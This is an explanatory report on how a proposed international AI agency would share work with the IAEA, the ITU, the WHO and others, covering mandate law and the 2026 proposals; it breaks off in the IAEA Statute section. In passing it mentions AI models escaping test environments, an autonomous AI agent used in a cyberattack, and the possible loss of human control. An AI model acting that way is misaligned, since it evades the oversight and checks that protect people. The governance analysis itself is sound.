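# How a proposed international AI agency would share responsibilities with the IAEA, the ITU and other existing bodies

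## What an international body's mandate is and how it is limited

An international AI agency is a proposed institution through which states would set common rules for advanced artificial intelligence, check that governments and companies follow them, and meet when a system becomes dangerous. Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed versions of it, but as of December 2026 none exists. Older bodies already do some of this work, or similar work in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) brings governments and companies together to agree on technical standards for communications networks, and now also works on AI. The founders of a new agency would have to decide which tasks it takes on, which stay with existing bodies, and which body has priority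 when two claim the same task.

An international body may act only within its mandate, meaning the tasks and powers that states have given it in its founding treaty or by later decision. An urgent problem does not widen that mandate, so a health organisation that discovers an alarming use of AI in biology does not gain authority over AI as a result.

### Where a body's powers come from

States can act on any subject, but international organisations cannot. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court in The Hague, gave the standard explanation in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion (a formal, non-binding legal answer that certain UN bodies may request). The Court said that an organisation has the powers its founding states give it, limited by the common interests those states want it to promote. It called this the principle of speciality,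 drawing on an older opinion about the commission that managed navigation on the Danube. That commission had only the functions its statute gave it, but could exercise them fully. A body with a narrow subject may therefore still have strong powers over it.

The founding treaty explicitly states most of a body's powers, and later decisions add tasks. The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements through which the main UN organs and their subsidiaries have issued mandates since 1946. (The Secretary-General uses "mandate" for each single request or directive, a narrower sense than the one above.) A later decision can give a body new work on a subject its treaty covers, but to add a subject the treaty leaves out, states have to amend it or write another one.

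Some of an international body's powers are implied. In 1949 the ICJ held that the UN has whatever powers are essential to its duties, even where the UN Charter does not mention them. The Court's predecessor had applied the same principle to the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1926. An implied power must be necessary to the body's duties, not merely useful. An AI agency with an express duty to inspect data centres could surely claim an implied power to hire engineers and buy measuring equipment, but an agency whose only duty was to publish standards would struggle to claim a power to inspect.

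An organisation's mandate also depends on its practice. Judges who interpret a founding treaty look at how the members have applied it, and settled practice that shows the members agree can support a wider reading than the text alone. Existing bodies therefore have a reason to start work on AI early, and rival bodies have a reason to object before the practice is settled.

### The question the WHO could not ask

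In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, the governing conference of the World Health Organization (WHO), voted to ask the ICJ whether, given the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO Constitution. WHO experts had written in 1987 that prevention was the only approach to the health effects of nuclear war, and the Assembly reasoned that prevention required clarity about the law.

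On 8 July 1996, the ICJ declined by eleven votes to three to answer the WHO's question. A request from a UN agency has to meet three conditions: the General Assembly must have authorised the agency to make requests, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO easily met the first. Some states objected that the question was really political, but the Court replied that a legal question with political aspects is still a legal question. The Court refused the request because the question did not arise within the scope of the WHO's activities.

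The Court first examined Article 2 of the WHO Constitution, which lists 22 functions. The judges accepted that these let the WHO deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures, but none of them concerns the legality of what makes people ill. A nuclear explosion injures people in the same way whether or not the attack was lawful, so the answer to the legal question would not change what the WHO had to do. The WHO could also pursue only the kinds of prevention that its listed functions cover. The judges found no implied power to address legality, since the WHO could do its work without one.

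The Court also argued more broadly that the Charter created a system in which the UN has general powers and autonomous organisations each have powers over one sector. The WHO's sector is public health, and its responsibilities "cannot encroach" on those of other parts of the system. The use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament belong to the UN itself. The judges wrote that if an agency could take up the legality of any weapon that might affect its objectives, the notion of a specialised agency would lose nearly all its meaning.

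Supporters of the request also noted that the Assembly had adopted its resolution by the required majority and that the UN General Assembly had welcomed it. The Court held that a correct vote cannot validate a decision that lies beyond an organisation's powers, and it treated the General Assembly's welcome as political support with no bearing on competence. The judges addressed the substance the same day, in response to a separate request on nuclear weapons from the General Assembly, which may ask about any legal question.

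The reasoning from the WHO's functions is open to dispute, and three judges dissented. A body with a duty to prevent disease might reasonably want to know whether the law forbids the cause. The argument from the division of responsibilities within the UN system is harder to dispute, and it also applies to AI. The WHO could study how diagnostic AI affects patients and advise hospitals about it, but a ruling on whether a state may lawfully use an AI-guided weapon would very likely fall outside its mandate, as the nuclear question did. A new AI agency would face the same limit if states made it a specialised agency and gave it the task of regulating military AI.

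A request within the requesting agency's own field meets little resistance. In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body asked whether a 1948 ILO convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike. The ICJ's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) applied the same three conditions and took only a few paragraphs to find that they were met, because the ILO was asking about one of its own fundamental conventions. One participant argued that the ILO should first try to settle the matter through its own machinery. The judges disagreed and answered yes, by ten votes to four (UN Geneva, 2026). The convention never mentions strikes. The Court based its answer on the convention's ordinary meaning and purpose, then found confirmation in decades of findings by the ILO's supervisory committees. An AI agency that interpreted its own standards consistently could hope for similar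 deference on what they mean, but not on whether they cover a new subject.

The agreements that let the WHO and the ILO request advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice exclude questions about an agency's relations with the UN or other specialised agencies. The IAEA's agreement has the same exclusion. If a new AI agency signed on these terms and then disagreed with the ITU over which of them should set a standard, it could not take the question to the Court itself and would have to persuade the General Assembly to do so.

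### Specialised agencies and the IAEA's separate standing

The sectoral organisations the Court described are the UN's specialised agencies. Article 57 of the UN Charter defines these as bodies that governments have created by agreement, with wide international responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. Article 63 provides for the agreements that tie them to the UN. The UN may recommend ways to coordinate their work (Article 58) and may open negotiations to create a new agency (Article 59), but it cannot give the agencies orders.

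The UN Commission on International Trade Law considered where in the UN system to place a planned advisory centre on investment disputes. Its *Establishment of the Advisory Centre within the United Nations System* sets out the choices that any new body faces. The General Assembly can create a subsidiary organ by resolution, as it did in 2016 with a technology bank for the least developed countries. States can found a specialised agency, of which the Commission counted 15, including the ITU, the WHO and the ILO. They can also found a "related organisation", which has its own treaty and a looser tie to the UN.

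The IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty are related organisations. All three check compliance with commitments about weapons. None of the 15 specialised agencies does this, which fits the Court's view that arms regulation lies outside their field. An AI agency that only wrote civilian standards could become a specialised agency, like the ITU and the WHO, but one that inspected data centres for reasons of international security would more closely resemble the three related organisations.

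A relationship agreement is a treaty between two international bodies that settles how they consult, share information and divide work. The one between the UN and the IAEA dates from 1957, and its 24 articles stand in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959). The UN recognises the IAEA as an autonomous organisation responsible for international activities on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, without prejudice to the UN's own rights in the field. In return the IAEA accepts a series of duties:

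- It reports to the General Assembly at every regular session, and to the Security Council when appropriate. It must report to both any case of non-compliance with its safeguards.
- It gives the Security Council information and assistance on request.
- It considers resolutions that UN organs address to it. The agreement does not oblige it to carry them out.
- It sends the UN its annual budget, on which the General Assembly may make recommendations about administration only.
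- It tells the UN in advance about formal agreements with other international organisations.

Each side may also place items on the other's agenda and attend some of its meetings without a vote. Both promise to exchange information fully and promptly, but either may withhold what a member state gave it in confidence. An AI agency that handled companies' trade secrets would need a similar confidentiality clause.

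The draft made the IAEA "primarily responsible" for peaceful atomic energy. The negotiators fought over the word "primarily" and struck it out at a joint meeting in June 1957, which on a plain reading made the IAEA responsible for the whole field. They then recorded a softer understanding in an exchange of letters, that the agency "will have the leading position in this field". Few other agencies had worked on atomic energy at the time, but many already work on AI, so negotiating a clause that made a new body responsible for AI would take longer.

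The agreement is weak on overlap. In Article XI, the UN and the IAEA recognise that avoiding duplication is desirable, and the IAEA commits to cooperate in measures the UN recommends. Nobody has the power to decide which of them should do a disputed task, and the text mentions a procedure only for disputes over staff employment. The arrangement depends on goodwill and on member states giving their delegates to both bodies the same instructions. The IAEA has also signed separate agreements with individual agencies, including the WHO, the ILO and UNESCO, according to its *Co-operation Agreements Between the Agency, the United Nations and Specialized Agencies*.

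### What a new agency might do

Under the principle of speciality, states would have to grant an AI agency each of its functions, and they may want to give different functions to different bodies, so it helps to consider the functions separately. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to do this, listed eight functions and noted which international efforts already served each. Several of the eleven researchers who wrote it were at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models a new agency would have to oversee. The table lists the seven functions that matter most for dividing work between agencies, alongside the paper's findings.

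| Function | What it involves | Model in another field | International AI efforts in 2023, per Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Experts agree what the evidence shows about abilities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, ITU |
| Standard-setting | Members agree technical or procedural requirements | International Civil Aviation Organization | ISO and IEC, two standards organisations |
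| Certification | A body formally finds that a state, company or system meets a standard | The aviation regime | None |
| Verification | Inspectors or instruments check whether a party keeps a commitment | IAEA safeguards | None |
| Incident response | A body warns, convenes and coordinates in an emergency | WHO in disease outbreaks | Not among the eight |
| Enforcement | Someone imposes a cost on a party that breaks the rules | UN Security Council | Not listed separately; export controls on chips come nearest |
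| Sharing of benefits | States without frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, get access and training | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | None |

Certification and verification sound similar but differ greatly in practice. A certifier can work from documents the applicant provides, and an applicant that is refused does not get a certificate. A verifier has to find out what a party may be hiding, so it needs access and the right to question what the party says. Ho and colleagues grouped both under monitoring compliance and warned that agreement gets harder as monitoring gets more intrusive.

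The paper's list also included three functions that have no row in the table here: safety research, joint development of frontier AI, and helping countries put standards into practice. In 2023, no international effort addressed these three, the distribution of access, or compliance monitoring. Efforts on the other three of the eight functions were limited. The paper described the work on consensus and standards as early, and the chip export controls were the policy of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, with no international organisation involved.

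Surprisingly, the 2023 list omits incident response. The literature review *International AI Institutions*, which covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, treats emergency response and the enforcement of standards or restrictions as two of seven basic institutional models. If a treaty followed the 2023 list, the agency would have to argue during an emergency that its power to act was implied.

Some of these gaps have since begun to close. The UN has created a scientific panel on AI, which adds to the assessment work, and several governments have founded national AI safety institutes that test advanced models. Practical help for countries has also grown. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments that the UN Development Programme completed between 2024 and 2026. That help concerns countries' readiness to use AI and is only distantly related to the safety of frontier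 models. Compliance monitoring remains a gap at the global level, because no body with worldwide membership has the power to check whether a frontier AI developer meets an international standard.

Ho and colleagues also observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. This pace of change makes a mandate hard to write. Suppose a treaty gave an agency authority over models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As training became more efficient, dangerous models would require less than that amount, and the agency would have no authority over them. The drafters could let the governing body change the threshold by vote, but states that dislike open-ended commitments would resist.

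The paper leaves open whether new or existing institutions should take on these functions. *International AI Institutions* notes that states have recently tended to expand the roles of existing bodies, because founding a new one is hard. A body expanded in this way faces the limits the WHO met in 1996, unless its members amend its treaty or its existing terms are broad enough.

### Duplication, conflict and gap

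When several bodies work on one technology, they can duplicate each other's tasks, set conflicting rules that nobody can obey together, or leave a gap where no body has the power to act.

UNESCO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) may already be duplicating some of each other's work on AI. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, developed an AI Readiness Assessment Methodology to put its recommendation on the ethics of AI into effect. Its assessment of India examines how well prepared the country is to develop and use AI responsibly, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*. UNDP runs its own national assessments, which give more weight to public services and economic growth. It describes its work as complementary to UNESCO's and points to a collaboration between them. The assessments may well be complementary, but a ministry that hosted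 both teams would probably have to answer many of the same questions twice.

According to the Secretary-General's United Nations review, two bodies can usefully work on the same subject if they choose to do so with full information about each other. They often lack that information, because more than 20 intergovernmental bodies in the UN system issue mandates and few registries gather the texts. A new AI agency would join a system that is bad at noticing duplication and even worse at ending it. UN News (2025) reported that several UN entities cite the same mandates to justify separate programmes and budgets, and that more than 85 per cent of mandates have no provision for review or termination.

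There are still few binding international rules on AI, so this example of a conflict between rules is hypothetical. Suppose the new agency required developers to send every member state the full results of tests in which a model helped with enriching uranium, while a nuclear-security agreement required governments and companies to keep such details secret. A developer could not comply with both.

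An outbreak caused by a pathogen designed with the help of an AI model would expose a gap in existing mandates. The WHO could respond to the disease. But under the reasoning of the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on the WHO's competence, it could neither rule on whether the developer had been free to release the model nor order anyone to withdraw it. No other worldwide body can currently do either.

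Two secretariats can often end duplication between themselves by comparing plans and dropping one of the programmes. If two obligations conflict, the states that accepted both have to set a rule for which one prevails. Coordination cannot close a gap where states have given no body the necessary power. For example, if states had given neither the WHO nor the ITU a particular power over dangerous AI models, an agreement between the two bodies would not create it.

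## The proposals for an AI institution made in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several governments, the UN Secretary-General and the heads of some AI companies called for new international arrangements on AI. Most did so in New York around the UN General Assembly's general debate, where national leaders and ministers speak each year. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The proposals are brief, and none sets out how a new agency would divide its tasks with the IAEA, the ITU or other bodies, so much of that has to be inferred.

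### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. In the text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories address three groups:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders who have enough access to judge the risks.
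- Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability that triggers extra duties or an international meeting.

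"Explore" commits the signatories to little more than talks. "Enable verification" is also weaker than "verify". It could describe an agency with its own inspectors, or one that only wrote inspection methods and left the inspecting to national AI safety institutes. Press reports used stronger language. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described the appeal as a demand for binding international oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the appeal. The closest term is "mandatory", which the signatories apply to testing before release. They address that demand to companies, but no company can make testing mandatory for its competitors, so governments would have to do it by law or treaty.

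The signatories do not name the existing mechanisms they want to build on. A government that wants the ITU to do most of the work could sign this text, and so could one that wants a new body. This ambiguity probably helped to collect signatures, but it postpones the difficult negotiation.

The text also gives overlapping work to governments and regional organisations, which are to develop common standards, and to the new institution, which is to set standards. The European Union, whose Commission signed the call, already has AI legislation and would presumably keep writing the accompanying technical standards. Without a rule on which standards prevail, a developer could face two sets.

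The signatories ask governments and regional organisations to share incident reports, but do not mention the new institution as a recipient. The institution would therefore have to convene states in a dangerous situation without any guaranteed right to the information that reveals the danger. The signatories also do not say who would set the capability thresholds or decide that a model had crossed one. The developer would usually know first, because it runs the earliest tests. The convening power would work only if companies had to report those results, and the call does not require this.

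Reports differ on how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the Finnish-language press release, also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave 21 countries plus the Commission. Another government may have joined overnight, or someone may have counted Finland's two signatures as two countries. The statement stayed open for endorsement, so the list may have grown since.

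The signatories include many countries outside Europe, among them Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. But Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The absence of the United States and China matters most because their companies build most frontier AI. If the signatories founded an agency alone, it could write standards and pool expertise in testing, but it would have few frontier developers to inspect. Its members would have to rely on indirect leverage, such as access to their markets or Dutch export controls on chipmaking equipment.

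Some of the absent governments had plans of their own. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20. France organised the Paris declaration on AI safety in November. On 12 November British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), promising to make international AI governance "more complementary and interoperable" and to bring their national AI testing bodies closer together. The statement does not mention a new institution, although Norway had launched the call for one seven weeks earlier. A non-binding statement between two AI ministers is weak evidence that Norway has changed its mind, but it does suggest that Norway is not waiting for an agency before cooperating in practice.

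### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore signed the call, and five days after its launch Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan gave the General Assembly a somewhat more concrete version. Garekar reports two separate ideas in the speech. The first was that states should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The second was that they may also need an international institution to do for AI some of what bodies such as the ITU and the IAEA do when they set common technical standards.

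A framework convention is a treaty that states negotiate in stages. They first agree on principles, a regular conference and a secretariat, and add detailed obligations later in separate protocols. The usual model is the UN climate convention of 1992, which set no binding emissions cuts for individual countries. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, added them for richer states but took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

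One advantage of a framework convention for AI is that parties can put a technical threshold in a protocol or annex and revise it without reopening the founding text. But the process can be slow. Thirteen years passed between the climate convention's adoption and the entry into force of its first binding targets, and after a similar delay, AI systems that were at the frontier when talks began would be long obsolete. Drafters could shorten the wait by adopting the first protocol together with the convention, though they would then have to settle the most contested questions at the start.

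A framework convention would not necessarily create the kind of agency Norway and Finland want. The climate convention has a secretariat that collects national reports and organises conferences, but it has no inspectors who can enter a power station. The convention Singapore wants and an inspectorate could each be created without the other.

Balakrishnan cited the ITU and the IAEA for their standard-setting, as examples of what a new body might do. He did not propose that either of them take on the job. Standard-setting describes the ITU well. The IAEA also publishes safety standards, but it is better known for its safeguards, and the reported passage includes no call for inspectors. His mention of the IAEA is therefore little guide to how intrusive an agency Singapore has in mind.

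Balakrishnan also called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. National regulators could carry out all of this, but Balakrishnan argued that the mechanisms must be recognisable everywhere, as traffic lights are, which points towards common rules, whoever applies them. The minister thought it too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. Balakrishnan also insisted that every state, including those without advanced models or large armies, needs a meaningful stake in any arrangement. That favours an organisation with worldwide membership over one limited to AI powers. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework in the debate.

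### The Security Council briefing of 23 September

France used its presidency of the Security Council that month to convene ministers on the risks of frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control.

France first had to show that AI was a subject for the Security Council, whose mandate is international peace and security. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, which serves both peaceful and harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The argument is fairly strong, because the UN Charter lets the Council determine what threatens the peace. The Council can also adopt decisions that bind all UN members. It is therefore the only existing body that could act worldwide in an AI emergency without a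 new treaty, provided that none of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, used the veto.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This objection would rule out even a modest agency if it had authority over national policy. The United States had nevertheless negotiated a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents, and six days after the briefing the White House signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. Washington might therefore accept a system for exchanging warnings but reject an agency that also wrote the rules and sent inspectors.

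According to the Center, China replied from the opposite position. This fits its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which supported discussions within the UN about setting up an international institution to govern AI. China's absence from the Norwegian-Finnish list is therefore poor evidence that it opposes an institution. It may instead object to a text it did not help write, or to particular tasks such as verification.

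Four people from outside government also briefed the meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes in some detail what each requested.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting incidents. The definition has to come first because if one country reports only attacks that caused damage and another reports every escape from a test environment, nobody can compare their figures or agree when to hold an emergency meeting. Bengio also asked for international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

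Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and assessing their risks. He also wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other about new vulnerabilities. Measurement standards are close to what the ITU and other standards organisations already produce. But the secure channels would carry details that an attacker could use, so a body built around open technical meetings would need new procedures to handle them.

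Only Dario Amodei of Anthropic explicitly requested verification. Amodei proposed systems that states could use to assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. Amodei also proposed global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, a notification system for incidents that affect global security, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

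That last example overlaps with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which already forbids its parties to develop such weapons, whatever tools they use. For most states, a new ban would therefore repeat an existing duty. The convention has no inspectorate, so an agreement on AI and biology would add most if it helped fill that gap, for instance through common tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The parties to the convention would still have to decide whether they or an AI agency should be responsible for those tests.

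Clément Delangue runs the AI platform Hugging Face, which was hit in July by a cyberattack involving an autonomous AI agent. He asked for stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, and suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Other defenders could learn a great deal from these traces, but a trace may also contain a working method of attack, so whoever collected them would have to decide who may read what.

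All four wanted better reporting of incidents, a function that Ho and colleagues left off their 2023 list. In Xinhua's account, none of them named a body to run it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, independently picked the same task. Schüür argued that national authorities should do whatever they can do well, and that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders. Schüür's example was detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, which would save every country from building its own monitoring system.

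Altman and Amodei run companies that a new agency would oversee, which affects how much weight their requests deserve. Reporting rules and measurement standards burden a developer less than intrusive inspection, although Amodei's request for verification goes against a developer's interest in lighter oversight. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies keep asking governments to act together on safety but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI.

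### Guterres's call in Barbados

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the next major proposal on 23 November at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, hosted by the UN and Barbados. He asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to the UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026), the framework would include common safety measures and testing methods, standards, minimum transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to apply these measures.

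Guterres urged states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) gives the deadline as "by next year", which also means 2027. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) summarised the suggested starting point, which was narrower than the full list, as agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

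Guterres did not identify who would provide the independent oversight. The next day he connected the plan to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to another existing UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He told the Security Council that states should use them to build cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Of the 2026 proposals, this one gives existing AI bodies the clearest role. But the panel assesses evidence and the dialogue brings governments together to talk. Neither has inspectors or the power to make a company hand over a model for testing.

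Guterres also compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, technologies that people trust because somebody holds their makers to account. These fields divide oversight differently between national and international bodies. National regulators approve most medicines without an international inspectorate, while the IAEA sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites. The comparison supports outside checks on AI developers but does not help to choose between national authorities and an international agency.

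Legally, the quickest route would be a General Assembly resolution. Any member state can table one at any time, Oweke told Stokel-Walker, and both the United States and China have introduced resolutions on AI before. Oweke also said states could give the panel and the dialogue more power when the two are reviewed in 2027 or 2028, which could be close to Guterres's deadline. A resolution could set up a new UN organ or widen the panel's tasks, but it could not oblige a state to let inspectors into its data centres. Inspections would require a treaty, a binding Security Council decision or the site owner's consent. Oweke thought that any UN role beyond hosting frank discussions would depend on persuading the US government, which Oweke called "an extremely uphill task". In late November Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions, which suggests that the General Assembly had no draft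 framework to negotiate.

The summit itself concentrated on building AI capacity. Its final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reported. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, and Guterres has separately proposed a global fund for building AI capacity. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, apparently the Norwegian-Finnish one. Many of the governments present want any agreement to cover both access to AI and protection from it, so an agency that offered only inspections would have little to attract them.

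The few suggestions about enforcement also came from Bridgetown, and none of them requires an agency. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both and wanted the power to stop a system to be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reported. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris declaration before they get access to markets. Such conditions give larger markets more leverage. A developer that dislikes Barbados's conditions can choose not to sell there, but it could hardly give up the whole European Union. Small states would have to impose conditions jointly, and they would need an agreed standard on which to base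 them.

### The candidate who wanted nuclear-style regulation

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to meet the one-year deadline. One candidate for the post, Ivonne A-Baki, had already proposed a much tougher model. A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, told the news agency AFP on 16 September that states should regulate AI as they regulate nuclear weapons. She considered an agreement between the United States and China essential and acknowledged that paralysis in the Security Council was a problem, according to *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), the Lithuanian newspaper Lrytas's version of the interview.

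A-Baki did not describe an institution and may well have meant only that AI needs strict international control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as holders of nuclear weapons and commits its other members to do without them, under IAEA safeguards. If states applied the comparison literally to frontier AI, the countries with the most advanced systems would keep them and all others would accept inspections. The signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call want nearly the reverse, because the models that worry them come mostly from the leading AI powers.

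On 4 December the Security Council had still not agreed on a candidate for Secretary-General, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Council, which sounds out its members in informal votes called straw polls. The Council held its tenth on 30 November, according to People's Daily Online's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica came first with eleven votes in favour and four against, and Lana Nusseibeh and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett tied for second, according to Enikos' *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a report in Greek. Eleven votes would be enough for a recommendation unless one of the four opponents was a permanent member and used its veto.

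The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* lists Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, as a candidate, but neither he nor A-Baki was in the top three. The best-known advocate of nuclear-style AI regulation in the race is therefore unlikely to become Secretary-General and make it policy. Whoever wins will have to decide whether to keep Guterres's framework and its deadline. The Secretary-General can press states to negotiate but cannot found an agency without them.

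### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, while other governments were discussing a new body. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier at an AI conference in Shanghai, and the Chinese government suggested that city as its headquarters. In 2025 Chinese officials presented the plan largely as a service to developing countries. The organisation was to encourage joint projects, widen access to AI, and help its members align their development strategies, rules and technical standards. The purposes announced then did not include inspecting frontier developers.

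China's action plan on AI governance, published when Li made the proposal, treats the UN as the main channel for that governance. This presents the new organisation politically as a supplement to the UN, but the plan can't replace a relationship agreement, which would set out the legal relationship between the two.

Whether the organisation would compete with a new agency depends on the function. Its purposes, as announced in 2025, do not include verification, which would be left to other bodies. Its work on sharing the benefits of AI would overlap more with Guterres's proposed fund and the plans made in Bridgetown than with the agency that Norway and Finland describe. Several such programmes could coexist, since a country that receives computing power from one source can still use training from another.

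The Chinese-led organisation and a new agency would be most likely to conflict over standards. If the Chinese-led organisation aligned its members' technical rules while the new agency wrote its own, two groups of countries could end up with different tests for the same model, and a developer might have to run both. The risk would grow if the United States stayed out of one body and China stayed out of the other. The two organisations could reduce the risk by adopting the same outside standards, such as those of the ITU, where both countries are members.

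They would also compete for governments' attention. A small foreign ministry may have one official for all of AI, who cannot follow two organisations as well as a UN dialogue and a treaty negotiation. Such governments will tend to favour whichever body gives them something in return, and China's offer of access and training is more tangible than a promise to explore an institution. But joining one body does not prevent a state from joining another. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, all of which China might hope to attract, signed the Norwegian-Finnish call two months after the Chinese launch.

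### Who would do what

The table sorts the proposals by the functions they assign. Its last column lists the most important functions that each proposer did not mention in the reported text or speech.

| Proposal | Function, and who would perform it | Wanted, but nobody named | Not raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian-Finnish call | Standards: governments, regional organisations and a new agency. Verification: a new agency would enable it. Incident reports: governments and regional organisations. Convening states: a new agency | Setting capability thresholds and deciding when a model has crossed one | Certification, enforcement |
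| Singapore | Technical standards: a new agency, if states need one | Testing before release, limits on autonomous systems, intervention when they misbehave | Verification of states' commitments, enforcement |
| Bengio | None | Definition and reporting of incidents, agreements on safe design | Verification, enforcement |
| Altman | None | Standards for measuring abilities and risks, incident reporting, secure channels for warnings | Verification, enforcement |
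| Amodei | Verification: states | Systems for evaluation and verification, testing standards, incident notification | Enforcement |
| Delangue | Disclosure of agent traces: companies | Standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents | Verification, enforcement |
| Guterres | Scientific assessment: the UN panel. Discussion among states: the UN dialogue | Standards, testing, incident transparency, independent oversight | Certification, means of enforcement |
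| A-Baki | None | Regulation modelled on nuclear weapons | Any division of tasks between bodies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as China proposed it in 2025 | Alignment of rules and standards, wider access to AI: the organisation itself | None | Verification, incident response, enforcement |

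## What the IAEA may inspect, and whether AI could fall within it

Balakrishnan and A-Baki both drew on the nuclear example when they spoke about AI in September 2026, and others had called for an "IAEA for AI" years earlier. Some use the phrase to mean that the IAEA itself should oversee AI, but most mean a new agency that would work like it. The IAEA cannot oversee AI unless its members amend its founding treaty. States are free to try creating a new agency, but IAEA inspectors rely on physical properties of uranium and plutonium that AI shares only in part.

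### What the Statute allows

The IAEA Statute dates from October 1956. Article II gives the agency two objectives: to spread the benefits of atomic energy, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its own help does not serve any military purpose. Under Article III.A.5 it may apply safeguards in three situations:

- to materials, equipment, facilities, services and information that it has supplied or supervises
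- to an arrangement between states, when the parties ask
- to any of a state's activities "in the field of atomic energy", when that state asks

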